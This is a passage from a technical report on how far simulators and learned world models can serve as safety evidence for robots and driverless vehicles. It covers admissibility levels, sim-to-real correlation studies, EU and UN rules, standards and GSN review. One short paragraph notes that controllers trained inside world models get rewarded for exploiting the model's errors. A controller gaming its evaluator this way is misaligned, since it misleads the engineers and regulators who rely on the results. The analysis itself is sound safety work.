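Quevedo and colleagues emphasise that the world model ranked the noisy policies correctly among themselves. But across the two sets of results, it scored a policy that almost always failed at least as high as the intact one. The numbers are rough, with a standard error of 15 points on the 50%. Still, the error changed direction as the actions became less familiar, so adding a fixed amount to every score could not have corrected it.

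Training a world model on failures can make its evaluations more accurate. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that a world model trained without failure data tended to overrate weak policies. According to the fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% would score about 26%, and adding failure data reduced that score to 19%. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed failed grasps as completed. Further training on the effects of alternative actions cut its average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *PlayWorld* (2026) uses recordings of a robot playing on its own, which include more varied behaviour than demonstrations do.

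Serious accidents remain scarce in the data, however. Xiaomi's model learned from 5.4 million driving samples, but only 12,000 publicly sourced clips of events such as vehicle collisions.

Developers also train controllers inside world models, as *World-Gymnast* (2026) does for robot arms. This can widen the gap, because training changes which actions the controller takes and rewards it for exploiting errors. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage. In each round of training, the method replays recorded actions in the world model and measures the average error $\varepsilon$. The larger the error, the smaller the share $\rho$ of generated experience in that round's policy update, and the shorter the length $h$ of the generated sequences. If the error at every step is at most $\varepsilon$, the distortion $\Delta$ in the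 training data satisfies

$$\Delta\le K\rho h\varepsilon$$

where $K$ depends on the task. On altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, this control raised success by 3.5 points compared with a similar method without it. The paper acknowledges that an average error is not an upper limit, so the formula certifies nothing.

### Five levels of admissibility

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels that a world model should reach before anyone accepts its results as safety evidence. Each level requires all the levels below it.

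| Level | Claim | Evidence required | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | The generated world looks plausible. This supports no verdict. | Scores for visual quality and stability over time | Generated sensor readings resemble real ones. |
| L1: Action-robust | The world responds to commands, and different commands have suitably different effects. | Tests of whether generated motion follows the commands | The vehicle turns left when the controller steers left. |
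| L2: Envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid only within declared conditions and up to a declared duration. | A declared training range, a limit on accumulated error, and a detector that refuses unfamiliar inputs | The simulator refuses a mission on a wet floor. |
| L3: Failure-attributable | The team can detect failures at and beyond the boundary, and tell whether the simulator or the controller caused them. | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for assigning the cause | The team can tell a vanishing obstacle from late braking. |
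| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Within the declared conditions, success in simulation predicts success in reality. | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes | Controllers that collide more often in simulation also do so in the warehouse. |

The boundary at L2 is harder to draw than an ordinary validity envelope because it depends on the training data, not on a design decision. Oefinger and colleagues suggest two ways to detect unfamiliar inputs. Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold using examples the model didn't train on, which gives a known rate of false alarms on similar data. The team can also train several world models and refuse any mission on which the models disagree. Both methods can fail with a new controller. Its missions may differ from the examples used to set the threshold, and models trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake.

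A simple version of L3 is already in use. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an object vanishes from the generated video just before a robot puts it down, a pass-or-fail judge counts this as the robot's failure. Its AI judge is therefore told to look for such glitches in the view from the robot's wrist and to give partial credit for progress made before the glitch. This is fair when comparing robots, but in a safety case a mission that ends in a glitch has an unknown result, because a collision might have followed.

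*WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models reproduce the type and stage of real failures. It compares six models on two real tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and a different model was most accurate on each. Evidence for L3 on one task therefore may not apply to another.

### The experiment on Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips of recorded drives, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. In each case, the model received a commanded path and generated a video, and a separate neural network estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

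| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0: The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| L1: Car performed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| L1: Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| L1: Car ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| L2: Growth of the average error | 1.06 m/s | 0.53 m/s |

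Vista produced the better video, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. A team that chose between them by visual quality would have chosen the wrong simulator for testing controllers. Good video therefore does not guarantee a correct response to commands. The experiment compared only two models, which differ in design, size and training data, so it cannot establish how often such reversals happen or why.

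Both models pass L1, but only because the pass mark is low. A model must perform the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance (one time in eight). Vista passes despite getting the manoeuvre wrong two-thirds of the time. Both models were also poor at starting and stopping, and a collision test depends heavily on stopping. The network that estimated the paths was off by only 0.77 metres on average with real video, so it cannot account for errors this large.

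For L2, the team measured only how long the average error stayed within half a lane's width, which was 1.6 seconds for Vista and 3.2 seconds for Epona. The team compared the generated path with the command instead of a real car's motion, so these results are not evidence of accuracy. A real car on ice doesn't follow its commands, so a perfect simulator of an icy road would do badly on this measure.

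The rest of L2, including comparison with real motion and refusal of unfamiliar inputs, remains untested, as do L3 and L4. Oefinger and colleagues explain that testing them requires real data and methods that don't exist yet, not just more computing.

### The ladder as a claim tree

Redrawing the ladder in the text form of GSN makes it easier to see which levels the conclusion needs. In this version, the delivery vehicle's team has replaced its simulator with a world model:

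```
G1 (goal): Inside the declared envelope, the real collision probability
           of controller release 3 is at most 2 percentage points above
           its probability in world model version 1.
  S1 (strategy): Argument over the five levels
    G2 (L0): Generated sensor readings stay plausible for 250 steps.
    G3 (L1): Generated motion responds correctly to wheel commands.
    G4 (L2): Inside the envelope, generated motion matches real motion
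             for 250 steps.
    G5 (L2): The world model refuses missions that leave the envelope.
    G6 (L3): The team can tell simulator failures from controller
             failures.
    G7 (L4): Inside the envelope, simulated collision rates correlate
             with real ones.
```

Oefinger and colleagues leave open whether the levels are in the right order and whether together they are sufficient. The order seems only partly necessary. The team has to declare the envelope (L2) before it measures transfer (L4) to know which missions to sample. But visual quality (L0) need not come first, because a world model with crude images could still predict collisions well, especially for a controller that doesn't use images.

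L3 does not have to come before L4 either, since a team can count how often real and simulated outcomes agree without knowing why they differ. Oefinger and colleagues describe L3 as a companion to L4 for failures outside the envelope, which suggests that L3 is separate from L4 rather than a level below it.

Skipping L1 is harder to justify than it looks. A world model that doesn't respond to commands and shows a collision in 5% of missions would give the right collision rate for any controller that really collides 5% of the time. It would still show 5% for a new release that collides 20% of the time. The team can rule this out by testing several controllers that behave differently.

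The levels are not sufficient for G1 because L4 requires only a correlation. A world model that halved every controller's collision rate would have a perfect correlation, but it would estimate 6% for a controller that exceeds the limit by colliding in 12% of missions. G7 therefore has to limit how far the world model can underestimate the rate, as G1 does.

The tree also needs a claim about the person or model that judges the generated missions. Quevedo and colleagues found that their AI judge rarely passed a failed attempt, but they tested it on videos from a real robot and a conventional simulator, where objects don't vanish as they can in a learned simulator. World-Gymnast takes the majority of five verdicts from its AI judge, which reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the judge makes every time.

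Finally, the evidence has to come from the version of the world model that the team uses. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed how a world model compresses images, and its correlation with real results rose by up to 0.45. Another change could lower the correlation by as much.

### Do rankings in world models match real ones?

L4 has the most published support, mainly from robot arms. In *WorldGym* (2026), a later version of the robot-arm work, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues found that success rates in their world model correlated strongly with real ones (a correlation of 1 would mean that the real and simulated rates lie on a rising straight line). Google DeepMind's team reached a similar result with eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies, and *Physical Canvas*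 (2026) tests a world model that predicts touch as well as images.

| Study | Policies and tests | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldGym* | 3 policies, 17 tasks, 10 trials per task | 0.78 across tasks |
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 policies, 5 tasks, over 1,600 real trials in total | 0.86 for one policy under changed conditions |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies, 4,186 generated trials | 0.989 |
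| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 generated trials per policy | 0.88 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks, 3 batches of 20 scenes each | 0.885 on average |

These results are impressive for such a new technology, and they are useful to a developer choosing between policies. They are much weaker evidence that collisions will stay below a given limit.

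One reason is that the correlation depends on how much the policies' real rates differ. Suppose a world model's rates are typically off by 3 percentage points. With eight policies whose real success rates run from 10% to 80% in equal steps, the correlation would be about 0.99. With eight controllers whose real collision rates run from 2% to 9%, the same errors would give a correlation of about 0.6. The delivery vehicle's team would be comparing controllers with similarly close collision rates, with a tolerance of only 2 points.

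A correct ranking can also be weak evidence for a world model. The three policies in WorldGym had real success rates of 18.5%, 20.0% and 70.6%, and the world model's estimates were 15.5%, 23.8% and 67.4%. The order is right, but with 170 real trials per policy, the real difference between the first two could easily be chance. The ranking mostly confirms that the third policy is far better than the others.

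A learned simulator can also have large errors when its success rates correlate highly with the reference rates. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies in two world models and in LIBERO. One model's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO's, yet it underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3 points. The other had a correlation of 0.99 and was never off by more than 7 points. The direction of the error varies. Google DeepMind's simulator underestimated success rates, while both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look too easy, although that study had only five real trials for each policy and task.

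The tests differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. In Google DeepMind's tests, the policies reacted to generated images, but each episode lasted only 8 seconds.

Driving has less evidence of this kind. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) gave a driving planner real camera images and the simulator's versions of the same images. The endpoints of the planner's four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres. Its decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames, though the other 1% matters if it includes the close calls. These results are good evidence that the generated images are realistic enough for the planner, but not that the world model moves the cars in them correctly.

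Most of these studies measure task completion, but a robot can complete a task dangerously. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says world models should preserve the policies' "risk profile" as well as their ranking and success rates, but its main measure is the correlation between success rates. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement depends on which policies the researchers test, and that a world model may misrank a controller that reaches new states or exploits the model's errors. A newly trained controller may do both.

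World models can already help with safety in a more modest way, by finding failures for engineers to check. Google DeepMind's team edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then ran a policy in the generated scenes. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both kinds of behaviour on the real robot with props. A false alarm wastes only a little time, but a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the world model may predict success where the real robot would fail.

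## What regulators and standards ask of simulation evidence

EU law lists what a company must document about the simulators it uses to show that the driverless vehicles it wants to sell there are safe, whereas a research laboratory can decide for itself how much evidence its simulator needs. The EU rules don't apply to the delivery vehicle, because it is not a road vehicle, but its team could use them as a checklist.

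### The UN guidelines and the EU regulation

The UN's New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) guidelines suggest how authorities can assess automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving under stated conditions. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. The guidelines are not binding, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* made a very similar assessment part of EU law. The regulation governs type approval, the certification a manufacturer needs before selling a type of vehicle. It applies to fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and to automated valet parking.

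The assessment looks at five properties of a simulator: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended tests. The manufacturer has to write a "simulation handbook" with evidence on these subjects:

- *Management.* The manufacturer records the changes in each release, stores every version that produced data for certification, and can trace each result to its version.
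- *Expertise.* It explains why it trusts the people who validate the simulator and the people who run tests with it.
- *Data.* It describes the data behind the validation and how it calibrated the simulator's parameters. If the simulator includes random effects, it must be possible to repeat a run exactly.
- *Analysis and description.* It states the purpose of the tests, the simulator's assumptions and limitations, and the sources of uncertainty. It also justifies the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality.
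- *Verification.* It checks the code for errors, estimates the numerical errors, and searches for inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. A sensitivity analysis identifies the parameters that affect the results most.
- *Validation.* It compares simulated and real values of chosen measures, such as speed or the moment of braking, and shows that they agree to within a threshold.
- *Uncertainty.* It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, calculates the effect on the results, and adds safety margins where necessary.

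The assessment sets the range of conditions in which the manufacturer can use the simulator as evidence. How much scrutiny a simulator gets depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need the full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides how much the rest need.

Two of the requirements go beyond what the evidence can show. The manufacturer has to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator works just as well in other scenarios. Verification is also supposed to assure that the simulator will behave realistically with inputs that nobody can test. Correct code alone cannot guarantee this, since a value such as friction may still be wrong. The requirements are even harder to apply to learned world models, because one recommended check compares the simulator with exact solutions, and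 a world model has no written equations to solve.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added technical requirements for automated valet parking, so that manufacturers could produce such vehicles in unlimited numbers. Until then, they could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. The amendment left the credibility rules unchanged, so the same kind of simulation evidence may now support much larger fleets.

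### The UN regulation and its unfinished parts

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved general rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will have to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The formal notice for UN Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries to incorporate into their own law.

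The negotiators' reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe an approach that relies more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global text likewise sets no minimum fidelity for simulators, but requires their quality to be proportionate to the risk. The text also requires manufacturers to document each simulator's scope, assumptions, limitations and numerical errors, and to explain any discrepancies with real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and would benefit from strict requirements.

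The UN regulation emphasizes coverage more than the EU's credibility rules do. Coverage means how well the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will face. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case. Manufacturers must choose a coverage measure and set a target for it. Foretellix sells tools for this, but the paragraphs it quotes support its main point that running many simulations is not enough.

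GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's proposed guidance on judging coverage. The guidance lists the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and says that none of these is enough alone. For the delivery vehicle, a count of missions by floor surface, load and starting distance would cover only the operating environment. The team would also need to count how often the vehicle had to brake, turn away or give up on a route.

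In August 2026, the experts on testing dropped a proposed explanation of criticality analysis from the guidance after failing to agree on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers can still use general UN guidelines from 2024, but have no new advice on how the required evidence should increase with risk. British officials have also found mismatches between the regulation's requirements and its assessment provisions, with some of each lacking a counterpart, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. A second phase of work is under way to address such problems.

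### ISO standards, UL 4600 and NASA

Neither the EU nor the UN specifies exactly how engineers should assess a simulator, and technical standards provide only some of the missing detail. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, requires developers to assess whether a malfunction in a software tool they use could introduce an error into the car or fail to detect one, and how likely other checks are to catch it. The EU's assessment of criticality follows this approach.

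A newer ISO standard, in final draft, gives criteria and procedures for assessing virtual test environments. It does not cover how to assess individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. A team that followed it for the delivery vehicle would still need other methods to support its claims about stopping, turning and sensor readings.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires a safety case that addresses a listed set of topics, including the tools that developers rely on. It does not prescribe a notation for the safety case. If a developer uses simulated results as evidence, the safety case has to include an argument for why the simulator's results are believable.

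Some schemes accept simulators that would be inadequate for a complete safety case. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, combines an assessment of the simulation model with physical checks. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that Euro NCAP's procedure allows idealised perception, in which the simulated car detects its surroundings without realistic sensor errors. The results can show whether the car responds well to a pedestrian it has detected, but not whether it would detect one in the rain.

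Outside driving, NASA has a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (2024). Barbedienne and colleagues list its main topics as data traceability, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the product and process. These largely match the EU's topics, but NASA's developers have to go through the requirements again whenever they modify a model, so the standard is best suited to simulations where a mistake would be very serious. The 2016 edition included a 0-to-4 scale for scoring eight aspects of credibility.

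A scale makes it possible to set a minimum score before anyone sees the results. A questionnaire from the French research institute IRT SystemX does this for five areas, with each minimum depending on how critical the simulation is, the design stage, and whether the model will become part of a larger simulation. The EU regulation calls for assessors to compare the level achieved with the level required, but it doesn't define any levels. GlobalAutoRegs reports that credibility levels are also among the unresolved issues in talks about allowing virtual tests under other UN vehicle regulations.

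### Where the required items fit in the tree

Most of the EU's requirements have a natural place in the delivery vehicle's argument:

| EU requirement | Place in the delivery vehicle's argument |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope of the tests | The top claim, which names the controller release, speed, floor and mission length |
| Release management | The simulator version in the top claim, and a link from each item of evidence to its version |
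| Assumptions and limitations | The assumptions in the tree and the limits of the validity envelope |
| Justified tolerance | The justification for allowing a gap of 2 percentage points in the collision probability |
| Verification of code and calculations | The claim that the software computes what its specification describes |
| Exact repetition of runs | The claim that the same random seed gives the same result |
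| Validation of submodels | The claims about motion, sensors and surroundings |
| Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis | The tolerances for stopping, turning, sensing and delays |
| Quality of the data | The argument for trusting each item of evidence, such as the log of test drives |
| Team expertise | The argument for trusting the evidence, because expertise is not a property of the simulator |

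The EU regulation's requirement on expertise addresses a risk that the tree omits. Even if every claim in the tree is true, an engineer who doesn't know that the simulator covers only dry floors could use it to approve a controller for wet floors. The requirement therefore applies to the people who use the simulator as well as those who validate it.

The tree also contains things that the EU regulation does not explicitly require, most importantly an explanation of why the property claims are enough to support the top claim. A handbook can have a satisfactory chapter on every subject without explaining this. The regulation allows manufacturers to validate submodels, the vehicle system, the sensor system, the integrated system, or any combination of these. A manufacturer could therefore validate only the submodels, even though errors that are acceptable in each submodel can together cause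 a collision.

The regulation doesn't require developers to compare the simulator's pass/fail verdicts with those of real tests either. Its examples of measures include positions, speeds, detection rates and the moment of braking. A simulator could agree closely with reality on all of these and still pass a vehicle that would hit a pedestrian by a few centimetres. Unlike the one-sided claims in the delivery vehicle's tree, the regulation also doesn't treat errors that make the vehicle look safer than it is as more serious than other errors.

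Changes to the controller are a further problem. The EU's envelope mainly covers driving conditions and scenarios, and manufacturers can reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. Reuse is reasonable for tyre or brake measurements, but not for paired missions, which the delivery vehicle's team would have to repeat after retraining the controller.

An assessor could still raise all these points when deciding whether the simulator is fit for purpose, but a manufacturer that treats the regulation as a complete list might not think of them until then.

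### A GSN argument for lane-keeping approval

A project at the Austrian research centre Virtual Vehicle Research shows how to connect such requirements in an argument. In an October 2021 presentation, Benedikt described how it was applied to the UN's approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed.

The team worked from the top down. It derived requirements for the simulation, including requirements on reliability, from the approval rules, a specification of the conditions in which the system would operate, and a specification of the vehicle model. The Credible Simulation Process guides the modelling work, and a Credibility Assessment Framework measures its quality. The team then presented assessors with a GSN diagram of the reasons for trusting the simulation, and called this diagram a *credibility argument*.

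For example, a lane-keeping system has to react when another car cuts in front of it. To test this in simulation, engineers need accurate distances between the cars, a realistic delay before the brakes respond, and the right braking force. Each of these becomes a claim with its own tolerance and evidence. Unlike a handbook arranged by subject, this structure lets an assessor trace the reasoning from the approval rule to a brake measurement and check at each step whether the supporting claims are enough.

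If approval rules omit something important, such as an unusual vehicle that the sensors might miss, an argument derived from them may omit it too. The delivery vehicle's team would have the same problem if it derived its tree from the EU regulation alone. Benedikt's summary describes the method but gives no evidence that it helped assessors find mistakes.

### Relying on manufacturers' own statements

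Rules and diagrams don't help much if the evidence is unreliable. In June 2026, Barbedienne and colleagues criticised NASA's standard and three other credibility frameworks for relying mainly on self-reported information. One of those frameworks came from IRT SystemX, and some of the critics had worked on its questionnaire.

Their concern is greatest when a model comes from an outside supplier. Suppliers often deliver models in compiled form to protect trade secrets, so a vehicle maker can run a sensor model but can't inspect how it works. The supplier may say it has validated the model, and the vehicle maker may repeat that claim in its own documents. The test data that would show whether the claim is true may also be confidential. Barbedienne and colleagues make a different criticism, that the EU regulation is general, qualitative and aimed at certification instead of scientific rigour.

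Supporters of the EU regulation can answer that it includes checks on the manufacturer's claims. The approval authority must assess the documents, and it may audit the manufacturer and carry out physical tests of the complete simulation tool. The manufacturer must explain why it trusts anything from outside suppliers. The vehicle also undergoes physical tests, such as stopping for a dummy pedestrian that crosses its lane at 5 km/h. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year whether the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the original assessment. General wording is also useful because the same regulation has to work for both a brake model and a complete virtual city.

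These are good answers, but physical tests of the simulator are optional, and the manufacturer chooses the validation scenarios, measures and thresholds. The regulation also forbids the authority from replacing the manufacturer's judgement of the team's expertise with its own.

A modest number of independent checks would make a considerable difference. Suppose that a manufacturer reports close agreement between simulation and reality in several hundred scenarios, and the authority repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If 10% of the reports are wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong report is

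$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 18%. Spot checks can therefore expose a generally unreliable record, but they will probably miss an error that affects only a few scenarios. The authority also needs people who can choose and interpret the tests. The qualifications of authorities and testing organisations are still an open issue in the UN talks on extending virtual testing to other regulations.

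### Simulators used for training

The EU's credibility rules cover simulation toolchains, which they define as sets of tools used to validate automated driving systems. A manufacturer can therefore train a controller in a simulator that nobody has assessed, if it has adequate evidence from testing. If it uses the same software for training and testing, the assessment covers the settings used for testing and doesn't show that the software is suitable for training.

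Focusing on simulators used for testing is defensible, but a flawed training simulator could then keep producing unsafe controllers until one passes the tests by luck. The University of York's guidance, by contrast, covers simulators used for training as well as testing.

ISO 26262 comes closer to covering training than the EU's credibility rules do. Its criteria for tools apply to both training and testing, because a training simulator can introduce an error into the controller and a testing simulator can fail to detect one. However, the standard is about malfunctions, and engineers could conclude that a simulator with the wrong friction value has not malfunctioned if it does exactly what its developers specified.

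Regulators are beginning to look more closely at how driving systems learn. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether the UN rules need changes for systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its concerns include how hard it is to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands, according to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed an audited management system for AI that would cover data, model development, testing and changes, without requiring a new approval for every model update. Training simulators would fit under model development. But such an audit would mainly show that a manufacturer has a process for checking its training simulators. To show that a particular simulator is good enough, the manufacturer would still need to make a claim about that simulator and support it with measurements.

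## How reviewers challenge the argument and judge confidence in it

The people who measure a simulator usually also write the argument that the measurements are good enough, and they know which conclusion they need. Somebody else has to look for faults in the argument before an authority or a customer relies on it. The review advice in SCSC's standard for GSN orders the checks from easiest to hardest. The delivery vehicle's tree of property claims is small enough for a reviewer to apply every check to it.

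### The order of a review

A reviewer first checks the form of the argument. No claim may depend on itself, every claim needs support below it, and a strategy must describe an approach instead of asserting a fact. Software can do most of these checks. On the vehicle's tree, it would report ten bottom-level claims without evidence, and the team would have to supply some evidence before the review could get much further.

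The reviewer next checks what each claim means. For example, one claim in the tree is that real missions start "close to an obstacle" no more often than simulated missions do. Imrie and colleagues' verification team took this to mean 20 to 30 centimetres, but a warehouse manager might take it to mean a metre, and the claim could be true at only one of those distances. The reviewer should ask for a definition before going on, because a criticism of an unclear claim may turn out to be only about its wording.

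The argument steps take more thought, because the reviewer has to decide whether the claims or evidence below are enough for the claim above. SCSC lists six things to consider:

| Attribute | Possible problem in the vehicle's argument |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The test drives include no heavy loads. |
| Dependency | The claims about stopping and turning both rely on the same cameras. |
| Definition | The top claim covers only dry floors, and the loading bay is often wet. |
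| Directness | A record of good programming practice is offered as support for the friction value. |
| Relevance | The test drives were compared with simulator version 1.3, and the claim is about version 1.4. |
| Robustness | The evidence allows a collision probability of 9.4%, and the limit is 10%. |

SCSC adds that a narrow pass on a pessimistic calculation may be more persuasive than a wide pass on an optimistic one. The 9.4% figure is less worrying than it looks because it starts from the upper confidence limit for simulated collisions. SCSC also advises reviewers to name the specific problem, such as "lack of coverage", because an author can do little with "insufficient argument".

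The reviewer then examines the evidence. For a log of test drives, this means checking that the log exists and supports the claim above it, who made it, and whether anyone competent checked it. A reviewer could also recalculate ten stopping distances from the camera recordings. Every mistake, such as the impossible collision rate in Imrie and colleagues' internal tests, lowers confidence in the rest.

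Finally, reviewers look for what is missing from the case. This is the hardest task because it has no natural end and depends on knowing the subject. For example, a mechanic who has replaced the vehicle's brakes may know of a fault that no document mentions.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) says that GSN offers little guidance on judging the quality or sufficiency of evidence. This criticism is a little unfair to the current standard, which includes the list above. But the list contains no thresholds, so two careful reviewers could agree that the vehicle's test drives have a coverage problem and disagree about whether it matters.

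Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has tried to make such judgements more uniform. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company scores each claim on two kinds of support. *Procedural support* means the company has written down a process, and *implementation support* means it can show that people follow it. Suppose the claim is that the vehicle's simulator gives repeatable results. A written rule that engineers must run several hundred missions twice for each release would be procedural support, and the records of those runs for version 1.4 would be implementation support. A team can easily have one kind of support without the other. Schnelle and colleagues also assess the status of each item of evidence separately from the support for the claim.

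They use the scores mainly for internal decisions about what to improve, and say this assessment is not conclusive on its own. Scoring from the bottom up cannot show that the claims fit together. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) says that Waymo's wider credibility assessment also works from the top down, with reviewers judging whether the arguments are suitable and reasonable.

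An outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, has audited how Waymo runs this programme. It examined policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and the international standard ISO 15026-2, according to Waymo (2025). The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a review process and uses it, but much weaker evidence for any one claim in the safety case, because TÜV SÜD assessed how Waymo manages and assesses the case.

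### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A reviewer's objection is more useful when it is clear what it challenges. Informal logic calls a reason for doubt a defeater, and Bloomfield and colleagues use two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. SCSC illustrates undercutting with a driver travelling at 80 mph, who therefore seems to be breaking the speed limit. If the road is private, the speed is still 80 mph, but the conclusion no longer follows.

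*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds *undermining* defeaters, which challenge the quality of the evidence. For example, a miscalibrated camera undermines the log of test drives. If the log is accurate but comes from the wrong kind of floor, this undercuts the step from the log to the claim. The terms are not settled. SCSC admits that its standard uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" differently in two chapters and promises to fix this in the next version.

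Bloomfield and colleagues' pattern for recording defeaters keeps the original judgement visible. It starts with a claim and a level of confidence, $c_1$, that takes no account of the defeaters. A second branch lists them and estimates the extra doubt, $d$, that they leave. A calculation step combines the two into a revised confidence, $c_2$, and a side claim has to explain why that way of combining them is valid. If a team were 90% confident in a stopping-distance claim and then found a 20% chance that worn tyres would make it false, the cautious result would be

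$$c_2\ge c_1-d=0.90-0.20=0.70$$

In practice, $d$ is often a verbal judgement. The team works on each defeater until it is no longer a significant source of doubt, and $c_2$ then returns to about $c_1$. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation "very much a research topic".

They suggest finding defeaters by examining incomplete cases, personal bias and gaps in testing, or by writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They also held two workshops where outside specialists challenged the templates. The weaknesses they list for simulated trials, such as insufficient fidelity, are also defeaters, and a reviewer of the vehicle's simulator could turn each one into a question about a particular claim.

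GSN's *dialectic extension*, introduced in Version 3, lets a reviewer draw objections on the diagram. A dashed arrow with an open head runs from the challenge to its target, which can be any element or any link between elements. The challenge may be counter-evidence or a claim, but a claim counts as a full counter-argument only when it has supporting evidence. If the challenge succeeds, a cross goes over the target. Someone can also challenge the challenge, so the diagram can record several rounds of objection and reply.

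SCSC warns that reviewers can easily attack valid evidence when the real problem is how the argument uses it. If the reviewer rejected the log of test drives because the vehicle was empty, every other claim that relies on the log would lose its support too, including any that the load doesn't affect.

Arguments from evidence are never conclusive, so a determined critic can always find another undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. SCSC therefore asks for judgement about when to stop. Far-fetched objections, such as that gravity might change next week, do not improve the case.

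### Three defeaters for the delivery vehicle

Three of the weaknesses in the vehicle's tree show how this works. The details are invented. In the text version below, labels that start with C mark challenges.

```
S1 (strategy): Argument over components, timing and software
  CG1 (challenges S1): With every permitted error present at once, the
      vehicle can hit obstacles that it avoids in the simulator.
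  G3 (goal): Real stopping distance is at most 10% longer than simulated.
    Sn1 (solution): Log of 60 test drives
    CG2 (challenges the link from G3 to Sn1): The vehicle was empty on
        all 60 drives.
  G11 (goal) [DEFEATED]: The vehicle's area contains nothing else that it
      could hit.
    CSn1 (challenges G11): Gate log showing 31 entries by staff in
         four weeks
```

CSn1 is a rebutting defeater because the gate log shows that G11 is false. CG2 is an undercutting defeater because the 60 stopping distances, though correct, are weak evidence about a loaded vehicle. CG1 undercuts the whole step from the subclaims to the top claim. GSN treats the arrows below a claim as a unit, so a reviewer cannot attach this kind of challenge to a single arrow and has to attach it to the strategy. If the diagram had no strategy there, the reviewer would have to add one.

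Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritising defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, the probability that they are right, and the effort needed to resolve them. On that basis, G11 comes first, because its defeater is certainly right and the argument for the top claim fails without G11. CG1 might come next because its test takes only computer time, whereas CG2 needs another day of test drives.

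Staff have to enter the area, so the team cannot restore G11 as it stands and instead limits the claim to times when the gate is closed. For CG2, the team repeats the test drives with cargo and finds that real stopping distances stay within the limit at 10 kilograms but not at 15. For CG1, the team runs the missions with every combination of permitted errors. The worst combination raises the collision probability by 2.6 percentage points. Tightening the limit on delays from 50 to 30 milliseconds reduces that rise to 1.8 points, and new measurements show that the real vehicle meets the tighter limit.

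```
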